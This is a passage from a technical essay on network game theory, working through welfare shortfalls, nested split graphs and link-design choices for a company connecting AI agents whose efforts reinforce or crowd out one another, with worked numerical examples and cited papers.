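The formula can be rewritten as 1 + ρ²/(1 − 2ρ), which is close to 1 for weak feedback and grows without limit as ρ approaches ½. For agents in one shared channel with δ = 0.1, ρ rises by 0.1 with every agent who joins:

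| Agents in the channel | ρ | Equilibrium payoff per agent | Optimal payoff per agent | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.617 | 0.625 | 1.013 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.781 | 0.833 | 1.067 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 1.020 | 1.25 | 1.225 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 1.389 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 2 | no limit | no limit |

With six agents, equilibrium looks normal, and the company could not tell from the agents' behaviour that the possible total had become unbounded. The same threshold appears in *Stochastic Graphon Games* (2019), which models a continuum of agents, each too small to matter alone. When all connections are equally strong, a finite optimum exists only up to half the spillover strength at which equilibrium breaks down.

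Golub's result depends on equal cost rates and on links that are symmetric and never harmful. He lists as an open question whether the strength of feedback still bounds the loss when cost rates differ and links help in only one direction.

### Denser networks fall further short

The welfare formulas also show what each added link does to the shortfall. With a_i = 1, optimal welfare is half the number of walks in the network, where a walk of k links has weight 2ᵏδᵏ. Equilibrium welfare is half the sum of squared centralities. Squaring an agent's centrality counts pairs of walks that start at that agent, and each pair forms one longer walk with the agent marked somewhere along it. Since a walk of k links has k + 1 places for the mark, its weight in equilibrium welfare is (k + 1)δᵏ. Subtracting one from the other gives

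shortfall = ½ Σ_k (2ᵏ − k − 1) δᵏ N_k

where N_k is the number of walks of k links. The factor in brackets is 0 for walks of no links and of one link, then 1, 4, 11 and so on.

The zero for single links means that agents get the full direct benefit of a link even if they don't change their effort. They lose only by responding too little to each other, which matters for walks of two or more links. A new link adds walks without removing any, so it always increases the shortfall. But it also increases equilibrium welfare, which the company should care about more. Four selfish agents who are all connected earn 4.082, while four perfectly obedient agents in a ring could earn at most 3.333. A company that judged networks by the price of anarchy alone would disconnect everyone, since the ratio is then exactly 1.

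The shortfall does matter when links are expensive. Suppose each one costs 0.4 to maintain. If the company could dictate effort, connecting all four agents to one another would add 3 to the total at a cost of 2.4. With selfish agents it adds only 2.08, and none of the networks in the first table adds enough to cover the cost of its links. Belhaj and colleagues prove results about which network is best for a given number of links. These apply to both kinds of designer, since optimal welfare is itself a sum of centralities at intensity 2δ.

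### When help runs one way

Suppose agent 1 maintains a library that the other three import, and gets nothing back. Then g_21, g_31 and g_41 are 1 and every other entry of G is 0. Agent 1 has no reason to work more than it would alone, so its equilibrium effort is 1, and each importer's is 1.1. Equilibrium welfare is 2.315.

Rokade, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Network Games*, derive the optimum for directed links:

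x = (I − δ(G + Gᵀ))⁻¹a

Gᵀ is G with its rows and columns swapped, so G + Gᵀ records both the help an agent gets and the help it gives. In the library example, G + Gᵀ is the link matrix of the two-way star. The optimal efforts are therefore those that selfish agents would choose in that star, 1.340 for agent 1 and 1.134 for each of the others. The total payoff is then 2.371, but agent 1's payoff would fall from 0.5 to 0.442.

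The spectral radius of G is zero in this example because help never flows back to where it started. Golub's formula, applied outside its assumptions, would give a price of anarchy of 1, but the true ratio of optimal to equilibrium welfare is 1.024. Feedback among the agents is the wrong measure of loss here because an agent can be very useful to others without getting any feedback from them.

One-way links also break the potential function, since an exact one exists only if g_ij = g_ji for every pair. Rokade and colleagues keep the same formula for Φ and measure the error. They call Φ an α-potential function if a change in one agent's effort never changes Φ and that agent's payoff by amounts that differ by more than α. For this game they show that

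α = ½ |δ| × (largest possible effort) × (width of the range of efforts) × max_i Σ_j |g_ij − g_ji|

The last factor is the total imbalance of the most lopsided agent's links. If efforts can range from 0 to 2, α is 0.6 in the library example. The agents' payoffs are only 0.5 to 0.6, so the guarantee is useless here. It is more useful when links are nearly mutual. If all four agents are connected and every link strength lies between 0.95 and 1.05, α is at most 0.06.

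The paper also bounds the welfare loss. Let μ_max and μ_min be the largest and smallest eigenvalues of δ(G + Gᵀ). Optimal welfare divided by welfare at the peak of Φ is at most

(1 − μ_min)(1 − ½μ_min)² / (1 − μ_max)²

provided that each link's strength δg_ij is small enough, which for four agents means below 0.125 in size, and that the range of possible efforts is wide enough. In the library example the bound is 2.03 and the true ratio is 1.009. For four fully connected agents with symmetric links, it is about 9.1, where Golub's formula gives exactly 1.225. The bound is a first answer to his question about directed links, but a designer would learn more by computing the optimum directly, which is easy once G is known.

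The bound is also on the total at the peak of Φ, which with directed links is only an approximate equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than α by changing its effort. In the library example, agent 1's effort at the peak is 1.159 and the total is 2.350, which is better than the 2.315 of the exact equilibrium. Rokade and colleagues imagine a planner who recommends this outcome to the agents. Agent 1 could gain 0.013 by ignoring the recommendation, so the planner would have to rely on it to forgo that gain.

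### Why links alone cannot align agents exactly and create value

In every example so far, the only network with no shortfall is the one with no links. A short argument shows that the same is true for any payoffs of the form used here, even if some links help, others harm, and some run one way.

Let the g_ij be any numbers, positive or negative, and suppose that some equilibrium x is also the welfare optimum on its network. Take an agent i that does some work, so that x_i > 0, and change its effort very slightly. Its own payoff does not change to first order, because x is an equilibrium. Total welfare doesn't either, because x is the optimum. The sum of everyone else's payoffs must therefore also stay the same, which means that

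δ Σ_j g_ji x_j = 0

In words, the agent's net external effect is zero. Multiply this equation by x_i and add up over all agents. Agents that do no work contribute nothing to the sum, so

δ Σ_i Σ_j g_ji x_i x_j = 0

The left side is the links' entire contribution to welfare. The rest of W is Σ_i (a_i x_i − ½x_i²), and each term is largest when x_i = a_i, the effort agent i would choose alone. Welfare is therefore at most ½ Σ_i a_i², which is what the agents earn together with no links.

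If all links are helpful, the condition is even harder to meet. Every agent works, so every link adds something positive to the sum, and a single link is enough to create a shortfall. With a mixture of signs, exact alignment is possible but brings no gain. For example, the four agents could form a ring in which helpful and harmful links alternate, with g_12 = g_34 = 1, g_23 = g_41 = −1, and the same values in the other direction. Each agent then has one neighbour that helps it and one that harms it equally. All four work at 1, the company could not improve on this by dictating effort, and the total is 2, the same as without the ring.

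The argument holds even when links are asymmetric or agents have different costs. It also holds if the designer gives some agents' welfare more weight than others', as long as every weight is positive, because the same steps show that the links' weighted contribution is zero.

It does need agents that are free to work a little more. Suppose the company connects all four agents and caps each one's effort at 1. Each would like to work at 1.3 but stops at the cap, which is also the best effort for the company that the cap allows. The total is then 3.2, well above 2. But the cap does this by taking away the agents' choice, and without it the same selfish agents would earn a total of 4.082.

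### How close links can get

The limit applies only to exact alignment, and a designer can come close to it while still creating a good deal of value. Two linked agents with δ = 0.1 earn 23 per cent more than they would alone and reach 98.8 per cent of the optimum. When spillovers are weak, the gain from linking agents is roughly proportional to δ and the shortfall to δ², so halving δ about halves the gain but cuts the shortfall to about a quarter.

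When spillovers are strong, adding links no longer closes the gap. Five agents in a shared channel earn almost three times what they would alone, but only 56 per cent of what they could earn. As the company adds links, selfish agents produce more, but the shortfall grows faster. Recovering it requires making each agent count its neighbours' gains, for example by paying it for the benefit it provides them.

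### Payoffs that need a different analysis

The limit depends on links entering the payoff as a product of two agents' efforts. A designer cannot tell from best replies alone whether a deployment fits this description. Bramoullé and colleagues show that games with local public goods, harmful neighbours and competing firms can all have the same best replies. For public goods, neither ½ Σ_i x_i² nor the doubling rule gives the right welfare.

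The limit can fail when payoffs reward conformity. Suppose four agents each choose a setting x_i for their output files, and each would choose 1 if left alone. A link lets two agents exchange files, which gives each of them 0.2 minus half the squared difference between their settings. All four choose 1, so every link adds its full 0.4, and a ring of four links raises the total payoff from 2 to 3.6. Dictating the settings could not improve on this, because a link yields its full value when the two settings match, and the agents already prefer the same one. If they preferred different settings, each would again ignore the loss that its own choice causes its neighbours.

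Markets are another exception. *When Do Markets Work?* (Li, Zenou and Zhou, 2026) studies consumers who trade several goods at market prices and are affected by what their neighbours consume, with a separate network for each good. In an example with two consumers and two goods, the market outcome is inefficient if only consumer 1 benefits from the other's consumption of the second good. Both would be better off if consumer 1 took more of the first good and less of the second. If each benefits equally from the other's consumption, the market outcome is efficient, meaning no one can gain without someone else losing.

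The externality remains in the symmetric case, but it distorts both consumers' trade-offs by the same factor. Because the total amount of each good is fixed, the market only divides the goods among consumers, and a distortion common to everyone leaves that division efficient. More generally, Li and colleagues prove that a market equilibrium in which everyone consumes some of every good is efficient exactly when consumers' centralities in any two goods' networks are proportional. This condition holds when everyone has the same number of links within each network, or when all goods share one network.

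A ring is such a network. If the four agents were trading fixed stocks of tokens and computing time under these assumptions, a ring for each resource would leave no inefficiency for the company to correct. When the agents choose how hard to work, the total is not fixed, and the symmetry only makes all four fall short equally. Each works at 1.25 when it should work at 1.667.

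## Which network gives the highest welfare when agents' efforts reinforce each other?

A company that cannot make its agents take their neighbours' gains into account can still choose the links that give the highest welfare when agents act selfishly. If links required no resources, it would connect everyone, because a new link never lowers anyone's payoff when efforts are complements. But links usually do require resources, such as the tokens an agent uses to read a colleague's notes or the engineering time needed to set up shared access.

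Belhaj and colleagues pose the problem in two stages. The designer first builds a network and pays for it, and the agents then play the equilibrium on that network. The designer wants the highest value of

½ Σ_i x_i² − cost of the network

A 2014 draft by Belhaj and colleagues calls this a second-best problem because the designer lets the agents choose their own efforts. They assume that δ is below 1/(n − 1), or 0.333 for four agents, so that an equilibrium exists for any network the designer chooses.

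If all links cost the same, the designer can first find the best network for each possible number of links and then choose the number.

### Three links among four agents

Suppose the company can create three links among its four agents, with a_i = 1 and δ = 0.1. Ignoring which agent takes which position, there are only three ways to arrange the links.

| Network | Walks of two links | Walks of three links | Equilibrium welfare |
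|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle, with one agent left out | 12 | 24 | 2.844 |
| Star | 12 | 18 | 2.827 |
| Line | 10 | 16 | 2.790 |

With four agents and three links, the triangle gives the highest welfare, even though the agent left out gets nothing from it. Welfare is a weighted count of walks, and any three links give the same number of one-link walks, so the ranking depends on longer walks. The number of two-link walks is the sum of the squares of the agents' numbers of links. The star (9 + 1 + 1 + 1) and the triangle (4 + 4 + 4) tie at 12, while the line has only 10 because its links are spread more evenly. The triangle has more three-link walks than the star, because a walk that leaves a leaf of the star has to come back through the centre.

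### Nested split graphs

The triangle and the star are nested split graphs, but the line is not. In a nested split graph, an agent with at least as many links as another is linked to all of that other agent's neighbours (apart from itself). The line 1–2–3–4 breaks this rule because agents 1 and 4 have one link each, but agent 1 is not linked to agent 4's neighbour, agent 3.

Every nested split graph can be built by adding agents one at a time and linking each new agent either to everyone already present or to no one. There are therefore eight such networks of four agents, because there are two choices for each of the three agents added after the first. The only networks of four agents that are not nested are the line, the ring and two separate pairs. A larger network is nested exactly when no four of its agents, taken by themselves, form one of these three.

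In a nested split graph, an agent with more links also has higher Bonacich centrality, whatever the value of δ. The graph has at most one connected group, in which any two agents are at most two steps apart. Any other agents are isolated.

Belhaj and colleagues prove that the network with the highest welfare net of costs is always a nested split graph. This holds for any cost that increases with the links, including costs that differ between agents. The result narrows the search for the best network. Eleven agents can be linked in about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ ways, but they have only 1,024 nested split graphs, which a computer can compare quickly.

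### The neighbourhood switch

The proof relies on one operation, the neighbourhood switch. It applies to two agents j and k, where k is at least as central as j and j has some neighbours that k lacks. The switch removes the links between j and all of those neighbours and links them to k instead. This keeps the number of links the same and always raises total payoff.

To see why, start from the old equilibrium, make the switch, and let everyone adjust in rounds. Let D be δ times the total effort of the neighbours that moved. If j and k are not linked to each other, then in the first round:

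- j lowers its effort by D, because it has lost those neighbours.
- k raises its effort by D, because it has gained them.
- Each neighbour that moved raises its effort by δ(x_k − x_j), or keeps it the same if j and k were equally active.
- Nobody else changes.

Welfare depends on the sum of squared efforts, which for j and k becomes

(x_k + D)² + (x_j − D)² = x_k² + x_j² + 2D(x_k − x_j) + 2D²

which is higher than before, since x_k is at least as large as x_j. After the first round nobody's effort falls again. Agent j has already absorbed its whole loss, and the neighbours it still has are ones it shares with k, which work at least as much as they did. Efforts can then only climb towards the new equilibrium, and the sum of squares climbs with them. If j and k are linked to each other, the proof first lets those two adjust alone. Their combined effort stays the same while k's part of it grows,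 and from there the argument runs as before.

In the line, the middle agents work at 1.236 and the end agents at 1.124. If agent 4 is j and agent 1 is k, the switch replaces the link 3–4 with 3–1, which makes a triangle of agents 1, 2 and 3. In the first round, agent 4's effort drops to 1 and agent 1's rises to 1.247, so half the sum of squared efforts goes from 2.790 to 2.805. It reaches 2.844 once the triangle's members have all settled at 1.25.

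If a network is not nested, some agent j has a neighbour that another agent k lacks, although k has at least as many links as j. Then k must also have a neighbour that j lacks, so the designer can switch links from either agent to the other and can choose the direction that favours the more central one. There are finitely many networks, so a best one exists, and it must be nested because such a switch would improve any other network.

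When agents have different linking costs, a switch could raise the total cost by moving links to an agent with a higher linking cost. The designer can avoid this by also exchanging the two agents' positions. So in the best network, an agent with a lower linking cost never has fewer links than one with a higher linking cost.

Sun, Zhao and Zhou (2025) show in *Sequential Network Design* that the designer does not need to know which of the two agents is more central, because moving j's separate neighbours to k produces the same shape as moving k's to j, with the two agents' places exchanged. They also prove that any switch that changes the shape increases the number of walks of every length from two upwards. A designer with another aim that more walks serve, such as maximising total effort, should therefore also build a nested split graph.

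The line needed only one link moved, but in general the switch has to move all of j's separate neighbours at once. Belhaj and colleagues give an example with 25 agents and 59 links at δ = 0.03, in which moving a single link to a more central agent lowers welfare. Their figures fit a network in two parts. One is a group of ten agents, all linked to each other, whose member j has an extra neighbour i. The other is a star whose centre, k, has 13 leaves. Agent k is slightly more central than j (1.406 against 1.401). Moving i from j to k raises total effort but lowers welfare from 18.03387 to 18.03376.

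| Who | Change in payoff |
|---|---|
| k | +0.0450 |
| j | −0.0438 |
| The 14 leaves k now has, including i | +0.0140 |
| j's nine colleagues | −0.0154 |

Agent k gains more than j loses, as in the switch. But j's colleagues also lose when j slows down, and they lose more than k's leaves gain. They work at about 1.37, compared with 1.04 for a leaf, and because payoffs rise with the square of effort, a small slowdown lowers a busier agent's payoff more. The full switch would move j's nine colleagues to k along with i. Agent j would then be alone, everyone else would gain, and welfare would rise to 18.60. The loss from the single move is tiny, but the example shows that a company that improves its network one link at a time can get stuck at a network that is not the best.

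Key players also aren't a reliable guide to which links to move. In a nine-agent example at δ = 0.19, Belhaj and colleagues find that the best available switch removes two links from the key player and none from the two agents that contribute least to total effort.

### A few hubs or one tight group

The theorem leaves open which nested split graph to build. With n agents and m links, there are as many candidates as ways to write m as a sum of different positive whole numbers, none larger than n − 1. Each number in the sum is how many links one agent adds when it joins the network. With four agents, there is more than one candidate only when there are three links, because 3 can be written as 3 or as 2 + 1. With seven agents and eight links, there are four candidates.

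The two main candidates are the quasi-star and the quasi-complete network. A quasi-star links one agent to everyone else, then does the same for a second agent, and so on until the links run out. A quasi-complete network has the largest fully connected group that the number of links allows, with any remaining links connecting one more agent to that group and everyone else isolated.

When δ is very small, long walks hardly matter, and the best network is the one with the most two-link walks. Belhaj and colleagues use an existing mathematical result to identify it. If P = n(n − 1)/2 is the number of possible links, the quasi-star is best with at most P/2 − n/2 links, and the quasi-complete network is best with at least P/2 + n/2. Ten agents have 45 possible links, so the quasi-star is best up to 17 links and the quasi-complete network from 28. A hub brings many agents within two steps of each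 other when links are few, but filling in a dense group is better when there are many.

An exception occurs when two networks have the same number of two-link walks. With ten agents, three links are few by this measure, yet the triangle beats the star because it has as many two-link walks and more three-link walks. The same tie can occur within a larger network. With nine agents and eleven links, the quasi-star has eight links at its first hub and three more at its second. Placing those last three in a triangle among the first hub's neighbours instead gives the same 96 two-link walks but 278 three-link walks rather than 272. Belhaj and colleagues state their result without this exception, although in their own simulations a hybrid of the two shapes is best at exactly this size, for δ between 0.001 and 0.04.

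The best network can change as δ increases. For seven agents and eight links at δ = 0.01, Sun and colleagues find that the quasi-star is the best of the four candidates, with welfare of 3.6687 against 3.6685 for the quasi-complete network. At δ = 0.1, the quasi-complete network has higher welfare than the quasi-star, 6.51 against 6.40. The ranking switches at about δ = 0.036 because stronger spillovers give more weight to long walks, and a dense group has more of them.

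This agrees with Belhaj and colleagues' comparison of every nested split graph for 3 to 24 agents at 10,000 values of δ. With few links, the quasi-star was best for weak spillovers and the quasi-complete network for strong ones. With many links, the quasi-complete network was always best. In between, some of the best networks were neither type, such as a quasi-star that leaves some agents out.

Which network is best in general for a given number of links and a given δ was still an open question when Sun and colleagues wrote in August 2025, though they ruled out some candidates. The question includes a well-known mathematical problem, posed in 1985, of finding the network with the largest spectral radius for a given number of links. Even less is known when agents also crowd each other out. Hiller (2020), in *A Simple Model of Network Formation with Congestion Effects*, proves that the best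 network is still nested if the designer dictates effort as well as links, but leaves open the case where agents choose their own effort.

### All or nothing

A designer who pays the same price for every link does not need to solve that problem. Here are the best networks for the company's four agents before costs:

| Links | Best network | Equilibrium welfare | Average gain per link |
|---|---|---|---|
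| 0 | No links | 2 | – |
| 1 | One pair | 2.235 | 0.235 |
| 2 | Line of three, one agent left out | 2.510 | 0.255 |
| 3 | Triangle, one agent left out | 2.844 | 0.281 |
| 4 | Triangle, with the fourth agent linked to one member | 3.174 | 0.294 |
| 5 | All pairs but one | 3.583 | 0.317 |
| 6 | All connected | 4.082 | 0.347 |

The average gain is highest when everyone is connected. The company should therefore connect all four agents if a link costs less than 0.347, and none if it costs more. An intermediate network is never the best choice.

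Belhaj and colleagues prove this for any number of agents, provided that each additional link costs no more than the last. The key step is to compare two agents, one of which has neighbours that the other lacks. Linking the second agent to those neighbours adds more to welfare than the first agent's links to them did. In the triangle, one member's two links account for 0.609 of total welfare, while linking the outsider to the same two agents adds 0.739. If the first pair of links added more welfare than it cost, the second pair must too, and the argument can be repeated until everyone is connected.

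The comparison has to involve whole sets of links. Each link in the triangle contributes 0.334, but a single new link to the outsider adds only 0.330.

With n agents and equal standalone benefits of 1, connecting everyone is best when

(n/2) × [1/(1 − δ(n − 1))² − 1] > total cost of all n(n − 1)/2 links

and otherwise the company should build no links. The condition printed in the 2016 paper omits the "− 1", which amounts to assuming that unlinked agents earn nothing. In the running example it would tell the company to connect everyone at any price up to 0.680 per link. Above 0.347, though, the agents would have been better off on their own. If the company could dictate effort, the right limit would be 0.5, which is why links at 0.4 each, as in the earlier example, pay off only with dictated effort.

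A small trial can be misleading when the best design is all or nothing. Suppose each link costs 0.3. Connecting all four agents to one another gives a net gain of 0.28, but every network with fewer than five links loses money. A company that tried a single link would see a gain of 0.235, less than the link's cost, and would be wrong to conclude that connecting its agents isn't worthwhile.

Intermediate networks become worthwhile if each additional link costs more than the last, or if the number of links is capped. For example, a company that can supervise only three channels would get the highest welfare from the triangle.

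### When some agents cost more to link

The all-or-nothing result also fails when agents differ. Belhaj and colleagues solve two cases, both with a total cost equal to the sum of the link costs.

In the first case, the cost of a link depends on whichever of its two agents has the lower linking cost. This would fit links where only one side has to host the shared material. The best network is then either empty or a core–periphery network, in which a core of agents is linked to everyone and the rest are linked only to the core. This is because if one link is worth its cost, linking any other agent to the lower-cost agent in that link is worthwhile too. For example, if links to agent 1 cost 0.1 and all others cost 0.5, a star around agent 1 has a net gain of 0.527, compared with 0.282 for linking every pair of agents.

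In the second case, the price of a link depends on the more expensive of its two agents, as it might if every link had to meet the stricter agent's security rules. If any network is worth building, the best one is a single fully connected group that leaves out the agents that are too expensive. If agent 4's links cost 0.5 each and the others cost 0.1, the company should link the other three agents in a triangle, for a net gain of 0.544.

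If the price of a link depends on both agents, for instance as the sum of a charge for each, the best network can have more levels than this. It is still nested, with the agents who are cheapest to link at the top.

### Building the network one link at a time

Companies rarely build a whole network at once. Sun and colleagues study a designer who adds one link per period, up to a fixed number of links, and cares about welfare in every period. They prove that however the designer weighs present against future welfare, some optimal sequence has a nested split graph in every period.

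Links cannot be removed, so a switch that improves one period's network may make the next period's network unreachable. The proof therefore changes the whole sequence of networks. It finds the first period in which two agents' neighbourhoods stop being nested. From then on, it redirects each new link from one of the two agents to the other, unless the other already has it. The new sequence is still feasible and stays nested for at least one more period, so repeating this step eventually makes the network nested in every period.

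A short-sighted designer, who always adds the link that helps most right now, gets a quasi-complete network in every period. For the company's four agents, these are exactly the networks in the table above, so being short-sighted loses no welfare. For seven agents and eight links at δ = 0.01, the designer ends up with the quasi-complete network when the quasi-star would have been better, but the loss is less than a hundredth of one per cent. At δ = 0.1, the designer ends up with the best network. The order in which links are built seems to matter much less than the decision whether to start building, which the short-sighted designer never faces in this model because links are free.

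### The star and the feedback limit

The earliest results on this design problem came from research on file sharing. In *A Study of Nash Equilibrium in Contribution Games for Peer-to-Peer Networks*, Corbo, Calvó-Armengol and Parkes (2006) consider an operator that cannot pay users to upload more but can influence who connects to whom. They fix the number of links and ask which network is best as δ approaches the highest value any permitted network can sustain.

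Near that limit, the network with the largest spectral radius gives the highest welfare, because its welfare grows without bound while every other network's stays finite. If the operator has n − 1 links, just enough to connect everyone, the best network is the star. For four agents, its spectral radius is 1.732, against 1.618 for the line. With one or two more links, the best network is the star with one leaf also linked to one or two other leaves, which begins a second hub.

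The star gives the highest welfare because every agent must be connected. With four agents and three links, a star has a spectral radius of about 1.73, while a triangle that leaves one agent out has a spectral radius of 2. With ten agents and nine links, the star's is 3, while putting all nine links among five agents gives 3.65. An operator should therefore build the star if it must connect every user, and the dense group if it can leave some out.

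Away from the limit, the evidence is computational. *The Importance of Network Topology in Local Contribution Games* (Corbo, Calvó-Armengol and Parkes, 2007) reports a computer search over networks of twelve agents. The networks with the highest welfare had the largest possible spectral radius across a wide range of δ. The search considered only connected networks, and the seven-agent example above shows that leaving some agents out can give higher welfare.

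Hubs also lower the spillover strength δ at which feedback runs away and no equilibrium exists. The network that gains the most from strong spillovers is therefore the first to reach that point as δ rises. A ring of any size has an equilibrium for any δ below 0.5, while a star of n agents has one only for δ below 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.1 for 101 agents.

### Identical agents, unequal payoffs

The company's four agents are identical, but a fixed budget of links gives the designer a reason to treat them differently. The table below compares the three-link networks with one that spreads the same total link strength equally over all six possible links, each at half its normal strength.

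| Network | Payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 0.781 for each member, 0.5 for the agent left out | 2.844 |
| Star | 0.898 for the centre, 0.643 for each leaf | 2.827 |
| Line | 0.764 for the middle agents, 0.631 for the ends | 2.790 |
| Six half-strength links | 0.692 for everyone | 2.768 |

Equality costs less than 3 per cent of the total here, and a designer might well accept that. Whether it should care depends on who the agents work for. If all four belong to one company, the agent left out is just a less productive tool. If they belong to four customers, one customer gets a worse service for no reason except its place in the network. (The conflict disappears when every link costs the same and there is no budget, since the company then connects everyone or no one.)

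*Designing weighted and directed networks under complementarities* (Li, 2023) finds that the best networks are hierarchical even when the designer dislikes inequality. In its model, links can have any strength and run in one direction, and the designer can have strongly diminishing returns to each agent's effort, so that it would rather have two agents at a moderate level than one high and one low. The hierarchy takes a generalised form of nesting and is often strict. An abstract for Li's 2017 talk, *Hierarchy and nestedness in networked organizations*, makes the stronger claim that all agents must have different centrality, even if the designer has a preference for equality.

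The running example shows how this can happen. Suppose the company has six units of one-way link strength, equal to three full-strength two-way links, and no link can exceed 1. Agents 2, 3 and 4 each draw on agent 1 at strength 1 and on one of the other two at strength 0.5. Agent 1 draws on each of them at 0.5. Every agent then draws on others at a total strength of 1.5 and works at 1.176, just as with six half-strength two-way links.

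If the designer shifts a little strength from the links among agents 2, 3 and 4 to agent 1, agent 1 at first gains as much effort as the other three lose between them. But the other agents respond to agent 1's effort with a total strength of 3, and to the effort of each of agents 2, 3 and 4 with a total strength of only 1. Agent 1's extra effort therefore prompts more new effort than the lost effort had supported, and total effort rises in proportion to the size of the change. The harm from inequality starts out proportional to the square of the change, so the gain is larger when the change is small enough. Equal efforts are therefore never best for this designer, unless it cares only about the worst-off agent.

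The argument does not determine how much inequality is best, and a designer who strongly dislikes inequality would stop after a small step toward it. The argument also assumes that the designer can change only the links. In *Equity Pay in Networked Teams*, where the designer also sets each agent's share of the team's output, the best contract reduces the differences that come from network position. Efficiency can also conflict with equality outside effort games. In *Investments in Social Ties, Risk Sharing and Inequality*, Ambrus and Elliott study people who form ties to insure each other, and find that the most stable efficient network also generates the most inequality.

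Adjustable link strength doesn't make spreading links across agents more attractive either. Sun and colleagues show that to maximize total effort when links are two-way, the designer should either set each link to full strength or leave it out. To maximize welfare, the best network can include partial-strength links, but no agent should have more than one of them.

### Hubs with limited context

Nested split graphs put some agents in contact with everyone else in the connected group. This may be impossible or useless for an AI agent, which can take in only so much text at once. The model has no such limit, so an agent with a hundred neighbours gets as much from each of them as an agent with one. Belhaj and colleagues note in their 2014 draft that the links in their model carry the effects of other people's effort, not messages, and that a separate literature studies how to design organisations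 to pass on information.

Hubs exist in practice. The 1,000-agent Fermat team, for example, had a single lead, but all its agents worked towards one goal, so the team is weak evidence about hubs among self-interested agents.

Two simple changes to the model show how much could depend on context limits. In the first, each agent can have at most d neighbours, and links are otherwise free. If the highest effort of any agent is x, that agent's neighbours each exert at most x, so its best reply is at most 1 + dδx. No agent's effort can therefore exceed 1/(1 − dδ), and all agents reach that level if each has exactly d neighbours. The designer's task is then to use up every agent's capacity rather than to choose a hub. With a limit of two and δ = 0.1, the company's best network is the ring, which is not nested and gives welfare of 3.125. Six agents would do equally well in one large ring or in two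 separate triangles.

Baumann (2021), in *A model of weighted network formation*, uses a softer limit, giving each agent a fixed resource to divide among its private purposes and links of different strengths. The agents choose their own links, so the model does not show which network a designer should build.

The second change dilutes attention, so an agent with d neighbours benefits from each at intensity δ/d instead of δ. Its best reply is then 1 plus δ times the average effort of its neighbours. Every agent with at least one neighbour exerts effort 1/(1 − δ), or 1.111, whether it is the centre of a star or half of a pair. The star uses three links and gives a welfare of 2.469, and two separate pairs give the same welfare with two links. Without dilution, the best two-link network was a line of three agents, which gave 2.510.

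Real agents probably fall between full dilution and none. A company could test where its agents fall by giving one agent the notes of one colleague, then three, then ten, and measuring how much each additional set raises the return to the agent's own work. If the tenth set helps as much as the first, the case for hubs holds. If it adds almost nothing, the company should pair its agents and save the cost of the other links.

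## What changes when one agent's effort replaces or crowds out another's?

The best networks found so far are for agents whose efforts are complements. When efforts are substitutes, the right choice of links depends on why an agent does less as its neighbour does more. Two coding agents that edit the same files hurt each other by creating merge conflicts, so the more one edits, the less the other gains from its own edits. Two agents that look for the same bugs help each other, because each has less searching left to do.

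### Congestion

When δ is negative, an agent's effort lowers the return to its neighbours' effort, as in congestion. Take two linked agents with a_i = 1 and δ = −0.3. Each one's best reply is 1 − 0.3x_j, so both work at 1/1.3, or 0.769, and together they earn 0.592. A company that could dictate effort would set both to 1/1.6, or 0.625, for a total payoff of 0.625. Selfish agents now work too much because each ignores the loss it causes the other. Correcting their effort adds only 0.033 to the total, whereas separating them raises it to 1.

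When links cause congestion, the agents' total payoff is at least as high with no links as with any network, whatever their standalone benefits. Each link adds the term 2δx_i x_j, which is never positive, to the total, and agents without links already choose the efforts that maximise the rest of it. A designer who can remove all such links should do so, for instance by giving each agent its own files.

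Cutting only some of the links can lower the total payoff. Suppose agent 1 has a standalone benefit of 3, agents 2 and 3 have 1 each, and agent 2 is linked to both of the others. Agent 2 then does nothing, because its neighbours' work makes its own not worthwhile, and the total payoff is 5. If the company cuts only the link between agents 2 and 3, agent 2 starts working a little, which reduces agent 1's payoff, and the total falls to 4.91. Cutting both links raises it to 5.5.

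### Contributors and free-riders

For a local public good, such as a shared list of known bugs, the payoff is

u_i = b(x_i + |δ| Σ_j g_ij x_j) − c x_i

where c is the cost of a unit of effort and b is a benefit that rises more and more slowly. If an agent would choose 1 when alone, its best reply is 1 + δ Σ_j g_ij x_j, or zero if that is negative. This is exactly the best reply under congestion with a_i = 1.

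*Public goods in networks* (Bramoullé and Kranton, 2007) shows that every network has an equilibrium in which some agents contribute and others free-ride. When a neighbour's work is a perfect substitute for one's own (δ = −1), one can easily construct such an equilibrium by choosing agents, no two of them linked, until everyone else is linked to at least one chosen agent. The chosen agents work at 1 because none of their neighbours work, and the rest do nothing because a neighbour already works at 1.

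In a star, there are two ways to choose. Either the centre works and the leaves free-ride, or the leaves work and the centre free-rides. Rosenkranz and Weitzel (2011), in *Network Structure and Strategic Investments*, put numbers on this with the payoff

u_i = 50 log₂(1 + x_i + Σ_j g_ij x_j) − 36.07x_i

If only the centre works, it earns 13.9 and each leaf earns 50, for an average of 41.0. If only the leaves work, each of them earns 13.9 and the centre earns 100, for an average of 35.5. The first outcome is better for any benefit function of this type because, when the leaves work, the centre receives three units, and the second and third are worth less to it than they cost to produce.

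The better outcome is also the less stable one. Suppose the centre's effort slips from 1 to 0.95. Each leaf makes up the missing 0.05, so the centre receives 0.15 from its three leaves and cuts its own effort to 0.85. The leaves then rise to 0.15, the centre falls to 0.55, the leaves rise to 0.45, and the centre falls to zero, so the leaves end up doing all the work. If one leaf then slips, the centre still receives far more than it needs and does nothing, so the leaf goes back to 1. As Rosenkranz and Weitzel restate the 2007 result, an equilibrium is stable only if every agent either works at 1 or does nothing, and every free-rider has at least two contributors as neighbours.

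The better outcome also depends on perfect substitution. Bramoullé and colleagues show that for any δ between −1 and −1/3, a star with three leaves has only one equilibrium, in which the leaves do all the work. If the centre's bug list is even slightly less useful to a leaf than the leaf's own, the leaf adds to it, and the centre starts to do less.

A company could prevent this by making the links one-way, so the leaves can read the centre's list but the centre cannot read theirs. The centre then has nobody to rely on, so it works at 1. At δ = −0.9, with the payoff above, each leaf adds 0.1 and the four agents earn 153 in total, compared with 136 when the links run both ways.

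### When a new link lowers welfare

These are the best equilibria for four agents with that payoff and δ = −1:

| Network | Links | Who works in the best equilibrium | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No links | 0 | Everyone | 13.9 |
| Line | 3 | One end agent and the middle agent not next to it | 39.3 |
| Star | 3 | The centre | 41.0 |
| Ring | 4 | Two opposite agents | 46.6 |
| All pairs but one | 5 | The two agents without a link between them | 46.6 |
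| All connected | 6 | Any division of effort that adds up to 1 | 41.0 |

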